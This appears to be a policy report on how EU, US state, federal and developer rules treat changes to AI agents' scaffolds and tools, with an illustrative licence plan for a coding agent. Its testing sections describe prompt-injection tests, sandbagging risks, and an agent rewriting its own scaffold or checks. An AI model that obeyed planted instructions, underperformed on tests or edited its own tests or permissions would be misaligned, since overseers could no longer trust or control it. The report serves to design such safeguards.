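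Even when a change requires a new assessment, an outside reviewer may never see it. For seven of the eight listed areas, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment internally. The provider of a recruitment system, for example, decides whether its own change is substantial and then assesses the changed system itself. In the eighth area, biometrics, systems such as face recognition sometimes need an outside assessment by a notified body. FDA also lets manufacturers make the first decision about whether a change needs a new submission, but if they decide that it does, FDA reviews the submission.

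### Changes fixed in advance

Article 43(4) exempts changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance, included them in the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Freyer and colleagues regard this as a form of predetermined change control plan, which EU device law has not yet adopted.

The exemption could cover some uses of memory. Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, which is roughly what an agent does when it saves notes and uses them in later tasks. A provider could assess the memory in advance and set limits on what the agent may store.

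A scaffold that engineers plan to install next year fits the exemption less well, because the system has not learned anything. The provider might instead rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen or planned in the first assessment. This could make the EU's route broader than FDA's plans, but the provider would still need to know enough about the future scaffold to assess it. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition means more work at the start but fewer reassessments later.

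Planning a change also doesn't ensure that it is safe for connected systems. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then retrains its system on more recent patients, as its change control plan allows, and makes it more accurate for older people. A given risk score now means something different, so the alarm system may receive inputs outside the range on which its maker tested it. Its performance could get worse even though nobody has changed it.

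An agent's behavior can also change when its sources do. Freyer and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that queries PubMed, a database of research papers. Its answers may change as new papers appear, without anyone making the kind of planned update that a change control plan can describe. Freyer and colleagues find that the proposed reform of EU device law does not address agentic systems.

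### When an integrator becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties, much as a US firm that remanufactures a medical device becomes its manufacturer. The same happens if a company gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of an existing system, even if it makes no technical change to it. This happens, for example, when it uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that filters job applicants. It is less clear whether the same applies when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some of them use it to compare candidates' CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

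Adding a browser to the coding agent would not trigger Article 25 unless the agent also gained a high-risk purpose, because writing software is not in itself a listed high-risk use. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare the change with. Schnurr identifies this as a problem for general-purpose systems as a whole, since the test for substantial modification relies on an assessed baseline.

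The gap widens as agents become more autonomous. An agent connected to a company's files might start sorting job applications as part of a larger task, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. Article 25 is written for cases where someone changes the system's purpose, but here the agent's own actions took it into a high-risk area.

If an integrator becomes the provider, the original provider must generally supply the information and technical access needed for the new assessment, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on what help they will give. But Schnurr finds no direct duty for an integrator to tell the original provider about a modification.

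### The Digital Omnibus delays

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed their start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The start was delayed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep an old recruitment system outside the high-risk rules by leaving its design alone, but rebuilding it around an agent with new tools could bring it under them. This protects companies from having to reassess every old product but gives them a reason to postpone improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

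The Omnibus also divides supervision according to who built the system. The Commission's AI Office will generally supervise a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities will generally supervise systems that independent integrators build on that model. If a developer and an integrator each add a browser to the same model, different regulators may supervise the two systems.

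The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose systems it supervises, order them to provide access and explanations, and fine them. The Omnibus also allows fines for breaking the duties to cooperate under Article 25, which could help integrators get technical information from a reluctant developer.

### Counting the computation

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, cover a model whether or not it has a high-risk purpose. Providers of the most capable models also have duties concerning systemic risk, which includes large-scale harm from misuse or loss of control.

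Commission guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes a significant effect if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

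This is a high bar even for retraining. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. When they do, their duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by another law firm.

The Commission's threshold is based on training computation. A scaffold or tool uses none, so it cannot cross the threshold however much it adds to a model's capability. For example, changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score by 36 points, but that change would count as zero towards the threshold.

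The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick explains that the guidelines treat all of the developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. The developer's duties therefore continue after release, including managing systemic risk. This avoids arguments over when an update creates a new model, but someone still has to decide which updates need a thorough assessment.

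### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, wrote its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to the systems people build from them. But signatories recognise that a risk assessment should include the system architecture, other software and computing power that people can reasonably be expected to use with the model. If a developer tested the model alone when customers were likely to use it with a command line and memory, its assessment would fall short of this principle.

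After release, signatories must keep assessing the model in two ways:

1. They run lighter tests at trigger points that they define in advance. The code suggests basing these on time, training computation, development stage, user access, the computation available while the model runs, or affordances, meaning what the model is able to do in its surroundings. A new browser would be a new affordance.
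2. They monitor the model in use and take account of serious incidents.

Depending on the results, developers may need to test more widely or repeat the full assessment. This assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, add safeguards and reassess. Developers can reuse earlier work that still applies.

Developers must also complete the full process before they release a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must do the same before a significant update. Under Measure 7.6 of the code, a developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The measure's examples of such reasons include material changes in the model's capabilities through additional tools or more computation, and material changes in how people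 integrate the model into other systems.

The code comes closest to a rule for scaffolds. It covers the right kind of change, and it applies even if the model isn't trained further. It also lets each developer write triggers for its own model, which might be more useful than a single threshold for all developers.

Its main weakness is that it puts the duty on the model's developer. An independent integrator that builds an unusually powerful scaffold has no duty under the code to test it or tell the developer about it, so the developer would have to foresee the scaffold or discover it through monitoring. Words such as "material" and "reasonably foreseeable" also leave room for disagreement. If a customer's scaffold raises a model's success rate at breaking into test computers from 10% to 15%, the developer must judge whether that matters enough to reopen the assessment.

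The Commission could not enforce the duties behind the code until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so it is too early to know how strictly the AI Office will interpret these terms.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

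The law does not specify how much modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this. This is a little like requiring device manufacturers to publish how they decide whether a change needs a new 510(k). Outsiders can criticise the method, but developers don't need an agency's approval for it or for the modified model.

A new scaffold probably would not require a report, because it changes the software around the model, not the model itself. A developer could define the changes that require a report to include major new tools, but it would then have to publish more than a competitor with a narrower definition. An integrator that trains no frontier models does not have to publish these reports.

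Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it focuses on developers of very large models and does not require them to get a licence before release.

### The federal order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

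The order does not mention updates. It refers to models "under development" and to access before release, so a new scaffold for a released model would not reopen the review. The order also bars using this part to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

Testing cyber capabilities directly, unlike counting training operations, could in principle detect what a scaffold adds. Whether it did would depend on which scaffolds the testers used and whether they retested later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

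Earlier agreements went further in one respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models both before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Access after release would let the government retest a model with newer tools, but it would not oblige anyone to report those tools.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August. An official confirmed this without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to its text. One policy adviser told Axios that the framework was a mechanism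 for cooperation before release.

How rules treat open models matters for scaffolds, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it with any tools they like. The developer can't see these tools or switch off access if one proves dangerous. A review of such a model before release would therefore have to allow for scaffolds that people might build much later.

The framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner noted, so the public cannot tell whether a developer is supposed to return with an updated model, let alone a new scaffold.

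### Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

The government soon used other means to restrict a model after release. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and the related Mythos model. The public lost access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress.

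On June 26, OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.6, as a preview for a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked for this limit. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear rules or explicit authority from Congress. The center often criticizes the administration, but Conner accepts in the article that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner's complaint about secrecy is hard to dismiss, because developers can't plan around criteria they haven't seen.

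By November, the public could use a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2. The Fable and GPT-5.6 cases show that a government can make access depend on what a model can do and who the user is, without waiting for another training run. Export controls could therefore apply to a model that a new tool had made riskier. But they are a blunt way to manage routine changes. A frontier developer has no public list of permitted updates like the one in a device manufacturer's change control plan.

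### Developers' own triggers

AI companies have also set rules for when they will retest their models. The versions below date from 2024 and 2025, and a company can change its rules at any time.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had two triggers for a comprehensive assessment. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of training computation with improvements in how well developers use it. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model, which can include better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no precise way to estimate how much they added.

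In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 referred more directly to products. It covered agents that substantially advanced the most capable systems, including important ones used only inside the company. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if those changes meant an earlier safety report no longer applied. Adding a browser to OpenAI's own coding agent could meet that condition.

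With a calendar trigger, testing begins even if nobody has noticed a dangerous change, and many small improvements are tested together. But if an integrator adds a powerful tool the day after a test, a six-month schedule could leave it untested for nearly six months. OpenAI's trigger could prompt a test sooner, but only if the company recognised that the new tool mattered. Using both triggers would cover more cases.

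None of these frameworks requires an outside integrator to test its scaffold. They also leave the developer to judge its own product, and a competitor that skips the tests can release its product sooner.

### A treaty with limits on training

Some proposals would stop frontier development instead of licensing it. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, published a draft international agreement. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³.

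These limits would not cover a scaffold built around a finished model. The draft would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer, which might include some work on scaffolds. The agreement would cap training far below the level of today's frontier models, so any new models available to integrators would be weaker. It would do less about existing models, which people could keep improving with better software unless other controls stopped them.

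### The triggers compared

The table treats the coding agent's new browser as the test case, and assumes that nobody retrains the model.

| Rule or proposal | What reopens review | Would the browser do so? | Who judges first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Possibly, but only if the agent is already high-risk | The provider |
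| AI Act, other systems (from December 2027) | A new high-risk purpose | Not by itself | Whoever changes the purpose |
| AI Act, models modified by outsiders | More than a third of the original training computation | No | The modifier |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | The developer's own trigger points, or a material change in risk | Yes, if material and the developer knows or could foresee it | The model's developer |
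| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not | The model's developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Planned release of a covered frontier model | No | The developer, which may volunteer |
| Unpublished federal framework | Submission before release; any rule on updates is not public | Unknown | The developer, which may volunteer |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Not immediately | Anthropic |
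| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Not by itself | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A major advance in agents, or a significant change in deployment | Possibly, if OpenAI adds it | OpenAI |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Bans training above fixed limits | No | Not applicable |

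## What would a change control plan for scaffolds and tools contain?

Nobody appears to have published a change control plan for the scaffold and tools around a frontier model. The closest proposals come from medicine, banking and AI safety research, and each covers part of what such a plan would contain.

### The nearest proposals

In 2025, the medical AI researchers Freyer, Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert argued that device rules were designed for fixed, narrow products and suit autonomous agents badly. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) summarises their suggestions. In the medium term, regulators could offer a voluntary alternative route that relies more on data from actual use, and could return a developer that misbehaves to the ordinary route. Later, an agent might earn autonomy in stages, as a trainee doctor does. Two groups of American researchers also want to license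 clinical agents like clinicians, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. These proposals concern how much freedom an agent should have, but a change control plan also needs a rule for each alteration to the agent's software.

FDA came closer to that question in August 2026 with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including agents. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper and stresses that it is not guidance. One idea in the paper is that a manufacturer would retest a modified device on "the same capabilities" it tested before the first sale, and could use a change control plan to arrange this. FDA also asks how to handle updates to a model that another company supplies, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's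 *GenAI* describes as a wide variety of advice.

AI safety researchers have proposed safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could revise the argument with each change, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves when and how to do so to later research. Work on checking agents' tools is narrower. *ProbeID* (2026), for example, addresses how to verify a tool's identity when the public registry that lists it changes, which can't show whether the tool is safe in combination with others. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that even if developers validate each tool separately, responsibility for the combined workflow remains unresolved.

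The closest match is *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026), which proposes letting agents that process loan applications change their scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed. The lender writes down in advance which edits are possible and which test they must pass. Each edit has a cause, a test result and a log entry, and the lender can undo it by restoring the previous version. Akhtyamov argues that this could make the edits predetermined changes under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, but no supervisor has reviewed the argument.

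Akhtyamov tried the idea in a simulation of a program that flags suspicious company owners. Partway through, the flagging rule narrowed, so the program began raising too many false alarms and searched for a scaffold edit to fix this. An edit passed the test only if it significantly reduced the targeted kind of error and caused errors in no more than 0.5% of the cases the program already got right. Across 90 runs, 144 of 7,449 proposed edits passed, and none of those 144 increased errors on a separate set of cases.

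Akhtyamov then replaced the test with a weaker one, which accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. It let through 309 harmful edits. In 49 of the 90 runs, the program ended up missing more than 10% of the owners it should have flagged. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cases that the program cleared, so an edit could reduce the visible errors by making the program flag fewer owners.

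The strict test also rejected the correct edit so often in the hardest version of the problem that the program recovered in only five of ten runs. Doubling the tolerance to 1% fixed this without letting through any harmful edits. The simulation used a random search instead of a language model. The search chose from a short list of edits that always included the right one, whereas a real agent could write almost anything. Akhtyamov's test guards against a program getting worse, but a regulator would also worry about the coding agent getting better at attacks.

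None of these proposals covers the scaffold of a frontier model, so the following plan for the coding agent is only an illustration, and its limits are invented.

### The baseline configuration

The plan starts from the agent as it was before the company added a browser or a memory.

| Part | What the licence fixes |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact version and its settings |
| Scaffold | One version of the code and prompts, including the loop that returns error messages to the model |
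| Tools | A file editor, a command line and the project's own tests |
| Permissions | Reading and writing inside a closed workspace, with no internet, passwords or access to live systems |
| Limits | One agent, 200 steps and 5 million tokens per job, and no memory between jobs |

The regulator has to review these parts together because the same scaffold can affect two models in opposite ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how often models avoided sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a task into pieces and combines the results, changed that rate by −16.8 to +18.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper recommends evaluating the intended model, prompt and scaffold as one system.

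The step limit belongs in the baseline because more computation can raise capability by itself. If the company raised the limit from 200 steps to 2,000 without changing any prompt or tool, the agent might complete attacks that it previously had to abandon.

Keeping the model version fixed requires the developer's cooperation. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that companies may change models in the cloud without notice. It advises users to log the model's identifier with every decision and to replay a set of recorded scenarios after each update. The coding company could also run the same few prompts every day and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

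### Sorting four changes

Suppose the company wants to make four changes over the next year. The plan gives each one of three treatments:

| Change | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | Record only | The agent gets no new access or computation |
| Read-only web search | Allow after tests | The company can specify the tool and test its main risks |
| Persistent memory with sub-agents | New review | The agent keeps changing after release and can make many attempts at once |
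| A scaffold the agent may rewrite | New review | Nobody can list the changes in advance |

The most frequent change is rewording a prompt. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on agents in banks, would require validation of every change to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each job. That might catch a harmful edit that looked harmless, but it would be impractical for a company that edits its prompts several times a day. Under the illustrative plan, the company only has to record the edit when it rewords an explanation. Removing a safety instruction, introducing a tool or raising a limit doesn't count as rewording. Since small edits can add up, the company also repeats its main tests every month with all the edits in place and compares the results with the fixed baseline.

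The web search tool sends a query to one search provider and returns text. It can't log in to a site, fill in a form or download a program. Calling it "read-only" is slightly misleading, because the agent could still leak a customer's password by typing it into a query. The company therefore hides fake passwords in the workspace and plants hostile instructions in the search results, then checks whether the agent leaks the passwords or obeys the instructions. It also tests whether search makes the agent better at hazardous tasks. If the agent passes all these tests, the company can release the tool without another review. A full browser would need a new review because it lets the agent act on other people's sites.

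The third change would let the agent save notes between jobs and hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are other copies of the model. The notes could change the agent's behaviour without a new version to test, a problem that *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also raises. A test on the day of release may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent behaves six months later.

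Sub-agents increase the number of attempts. If one agent succeeds at an attack 3% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent agents succeeds is 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Copies of a model tend to fail at the same things, so the real gain may be smaller. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 coding agents from one model family on 55 software tasks. All 30 failed on at least one task in common, and most of them failed on each of 23 tasks. But sub-agents that share a memory could also do better than independent ones, because each can build on what the others have found. The company would struggle to predict the effect of adding sub-agents, so the regulator should look at the finished system.

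After that review, the company shouldn't need permission for every note the agent saves. The regulator could authorise the memory with controls like those in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which limit the kinds of information an agent may save, filter out known unsafe content and log the source of every change. The agent could save notes about a project's coding conventions, but not passwords or working attacks.

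A scaffold that the agent may rewrite is the hardest case. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an agent revising its own work must run into diminishing returns while the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. They hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge this set even if the weights are frozen. For example, an agent held up by an unreliable test might write a script that isolates the fault, then use it in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't check before. They describe an experiment to test this but have not run it.

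The problem for a licence exists even if they are wrong, because a plan authorises listed changes and an agent that can write any code may produce one that isn't on the list. A regulator could authorise a limited version similar to Akhtyamov's, in which the agent chooses from a fixed set of edits and each edit must pass a test before use. The agent must not be able to edit the test, the log or its own permissions.

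### Testing against a capability ceiling

For web search, the company has to test that the agent is still good at fixing bugs, which a non-inferiority test can show. It also has to test that the agent's ability to do hazardous tasks stays below a ceiling set by the regulator.

A ceiling, like a non-inferiority margin, reverses the burden of proof. If the ceiling is a 5% success rate at breaking into realistic test networks, the company must show that the rate is below 5%, and an unclear result leads to a review.

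The simplest test requires every attempt to fail. If the true success rate were exactly 5%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.95, and *n* independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.95ⁿ. The company needs this probability to be no more than 5% to have 95% confidence:

- With 58 attempts, it is 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1%, which is slightly too high.
- With 59 attempts, it is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%, which is low enough.

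The company therefore needs 59 failures in 59 trials. Fifty-nine is a manageable number, but the test is harsh on safe systems. An agent whose true rate is only 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials and so failing the test. A larger test can allow a few successes and still give 95% confidence:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1% fails the test |
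|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |

The company must choose a row before it starts testing. Otherwise it could run 59 trials, see one success and extend the test to 93, which would give an unsafe agent another chance to pass. Lower ceilings require many more trials. With no successes allowed, a ceiling of 1% takes 299, and one of 0.1% takes 2,995.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent the hazard the regulator cares about. Fifty-nine trials on one network might all fail because of a single obstacle, and they would be weak evidence about other networks. The company should sample 59 different tasks, but even these could share a weakness in their design. The plan must also state how many attempts make up a trial. An attacker who can try ten times, with a 5% chance of success each time, has about a 40% chance of getting in if the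 attempts are independent. If that is the realistic threat, each trial should consist of ten attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the testers got the best performance they could from the agent. If a better prompt would have led to ten successes, 59 failures show mainly that the testers used a bad prompt. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that any one-time test of a frontier model gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. A licence can't remove this problem, but it can require a serious effort:

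- The testers switch off safeguards that an attacker might bypass, try several prompts and scaffolds, and allow more steps than the licence does.
- They include easier tasks that the agent should be able to complete. If it fails those, a broken tool or a deliberately weak effort may explain the other failures.
- They don't count a refusal as evidence of inability.
- They report how much time and computation they spent looking for better performance.

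The regulator should then set the ceiling below the level that would cause real concern, though nobody can yet say exactly how far below. Anthropic, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also quote, considers the science of evaluation too immature for anyone to predict exactly how large a buffer a developer needs.

Scoring can also go wrong, especially if a language model does it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no standards for validating language models used as judges. The paper proposes that manufacturers also have clinicians independently evaluate any change a judge has selected. Similarly, the coding company should not use the same model to choose scaffold edits and to decide whether they pass. It can score many break-ins without a judge by hiding a secret file on the target machine and checking whether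 the agent retrieved it.

### Approving tools by class

Customers will want tools besides web search. If the company offers 20 tools and a customer can turn each one on or off, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Running 59 trials on each would take nearly 62 million in total. Approving each tool separately would be manageable, but it would not show what the tools can do together.

A regulator could instead approve classes of tools, much as FDA sets common requirements for interoperable insulin pumps. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) offers a starting point. It examined 177,000 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting agents to other software. It sorts tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and by whether their purpose is narrow or general. The table uses its examples, with treatments added for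 illustration:

| Type of tool | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets: record only | Searching the internet: allow after tests |
| Reasoning | Working through biomedical research questions: new review because of the subject | Checking any website's accessibility: allow after tests |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency: new review | Controlling a computer with mouse clicks: new review |

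General-purpose action tools add the most to what an agent can do. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that action tools, both general-purpose and narrow, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use in the data. The biomedical example shows that the regulator can't rely on these six classes alone, because a narrow reasoning tool could matter more than a general-purpose tool if it helps with a dangerous subject.

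Each approved class of tools would have a specification covering what the tools may read or change, how they log their use, and what they do when a connection fails. The company could test a class by turning on many of its tools at once, assuming that an agent with more tools can do more.

That assumption sometimes fails. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave two models the same extra tools for operating a computer. The tools raised the score of a model trained to reason step by step and lowered the score of one that wasn't. The second model sometimes invented tool names or declared success too early. An agent with 20 tools might therefore fail at an attack it could manage with three. The company should also test small sets of tools that experts consider dangerous, and an approval should name the model as well as the class.

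Testing by class could still miss a harmful combination. The company can reduce this risk by checking which combinations customers use and testing the most common and most powerful ones. It must also make sure an approved tool stays the same, for example by storing a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. This works for a tool the company runs itself, but software on someone else's server can change without the company seeing its code.

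### Who should hold the licence?

The model's developer, the integrator and the organisation that uses the agent each know different things and control different parts.

| Possible holder | What it knows best | What it can't easily control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its hazardous capabilities and coming updates | Other companies' scaffolds, especially around models with public weights |
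| Integrator | The scaffold, the tools and every planned change to them | The model's training and updates |
| Deploying organisation | Its users, its data and the permissions it has granted | The design of the model and the scaffold |

Licensing developers would be simplest for the regulator, because there are few of them and they have the most expertise. But a developer would then be responsible for scaffolds it had never seen, so it might inspect customers' software or forbid outside scaffolds. A ban would also protect the developer's own products from competition.

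Deploying organisations could stop a dangerous agent quickly, and some will need their own controls anyway. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* says hospitals should manage model updates much as they manage their lists of approved drugs, with tests, a traceable approval and no silent version changes. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) says a bank's risk and compliance staff should approve material changes to its agents. But if deploying organisations held the licences, thousands of them would have to repeat tests that few could carry out well. They may not even know which agents their staff use. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a detector that looks for unapproved agents by reading configuration files in a user's profile, but it misses tools declared in a project's own folder.

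The integrator is the best choice for the coding agent, because it decides on the changes and can test them before release. Its main disadvantage is that it lacks the developer's confidential information. FDA's discussion paper suggests a partial solution, a "foundation model master file". The developer would voluntarily give the regulator information about its model, and the regulator would keep it confidential. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the developer to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug's manufacturer, but FDA needs to know them. A model's developer could file its tests of hazardous capabilities, and the regulator could consult them when it reviews the integrator's plan.

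The developer would still have to give notice before it changed or withdrew the model, and the deploying organisation would still have to keep within the licensed permissions. If the organisation rewrote the scaffold or connected an unapproved tool, it would become an integrator and need its own licence, much as a repair firm can become a device manufacturer. A developer that sells its own coding agent would be the agent's integrator and hold the licence.

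### Logs, incident reports and rollback

The company needs one log for changes and another for what the agent does. The change log records each edit, the reason for it, the test results and who approved it, including edits that failed. Akhtyamov's design writes this record before releasing the edit and links each entry to the one before, so anyone checking the log can tell if an entry has been removed or reordered. The log can prove which scaffold was in use, but the same scaffold may behave differently later because the hosted model or the data from a tool may have changed.

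*Recursive Governance* recommends that the activity log record the time of each run, the tools the agent used, what they returned and the final output. Its scheme also compares a hash of the current prompt with the hash of the approved prompt at every run, and suspends the agent if they differ. Banks typically keep such records for seven years. A coding agent's log may contain customers' private code, so the company would have to restrict access and perhaps keep the full text for less time than the hashes.

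The plan should define incidents in advance. For the coding agent, these could include leaving the closed workspace, using a tool without permission, following a hostile instruction from a web page and exceeding the ceiling in a later test. A deploying organisation would tell the integrator within a day, and the integrator would tell the regulator and the developer within three days. Near misses should count too, such as a firewall stopping the agent from sending out a password, because the next customer may not have that firewall.

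After a serious incident, the company would suspend the change and return to the last approved version. It should practise this before release, since the old scaffold may no longer work with customers' current files, or the developer may have withdrawn the old model. Even when rollback works, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that restoring code doesn't reverse actions already taken or automatically restore other parts of the system's state. If the agent has saved a false note, the old scaffold could read it again unless the company also restores the memory. If the agent has leaked a password, the customer must change it. If the agent has published a malicious package, the company has to get the package removed and warn everyone who installed it.

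## How strong are the objections to such a licence?

The illustrative plan assumes that a regulator should license AI agents, which many people dispute. Some of their objections apply to any rule that requires permission before release, while others apply mainly to adopting medical device law's treatment of changes.

### The case for approval before release

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a meeting of experts on drugs and AI, explains what such a process might achieve. It would put the burden of proof on the company, so the public would not have to suffer harm and then show who caused it. It would also produce knowledge, as happened with drugs, where people learned much about how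 they work only after FDA gave companies a reason to find out. And a company that will need the same regulator's approval for its next product has a strong reason to follow the rules, whereas a large technology company can treat fines as a business expense.

When the AI Now Institute asked experts whether AI needs its own FDA, many answered "No, at least not in that exact form". The institute thinks the FDA approach best suits particular applications. The approach may be unworkable for general models because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance.

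Carpenter and Ezell reach a similar view by asking why approval works for drugs. FDA can identify both the product and the company, knows which injuries to look for and can observe the trials. The number of companies is manageable, and doctors and insurers help keep unapproved products off the market. Frontier AI does not yet meet enough of these conditions, but Carpenter and Ezell think it could in future. In 1906, Congress gave the federal government power only over drugs already on sale. It did not require proof of safety before sale until 1938, or proof of effectiveness until 1962.

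### A model without an intended use

The FDA judges a device by how well and how safely it serves a stated purpose. A frontier model can help with a tax return, a symphony or a computer virus, and its developer may claim only that it is useful. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue that no agency could have the expertise to judge every use, from policing to video games, and that an agency that tried would end up regulating the whole economy. They would rather strengthen the agencies that already oversee each field.

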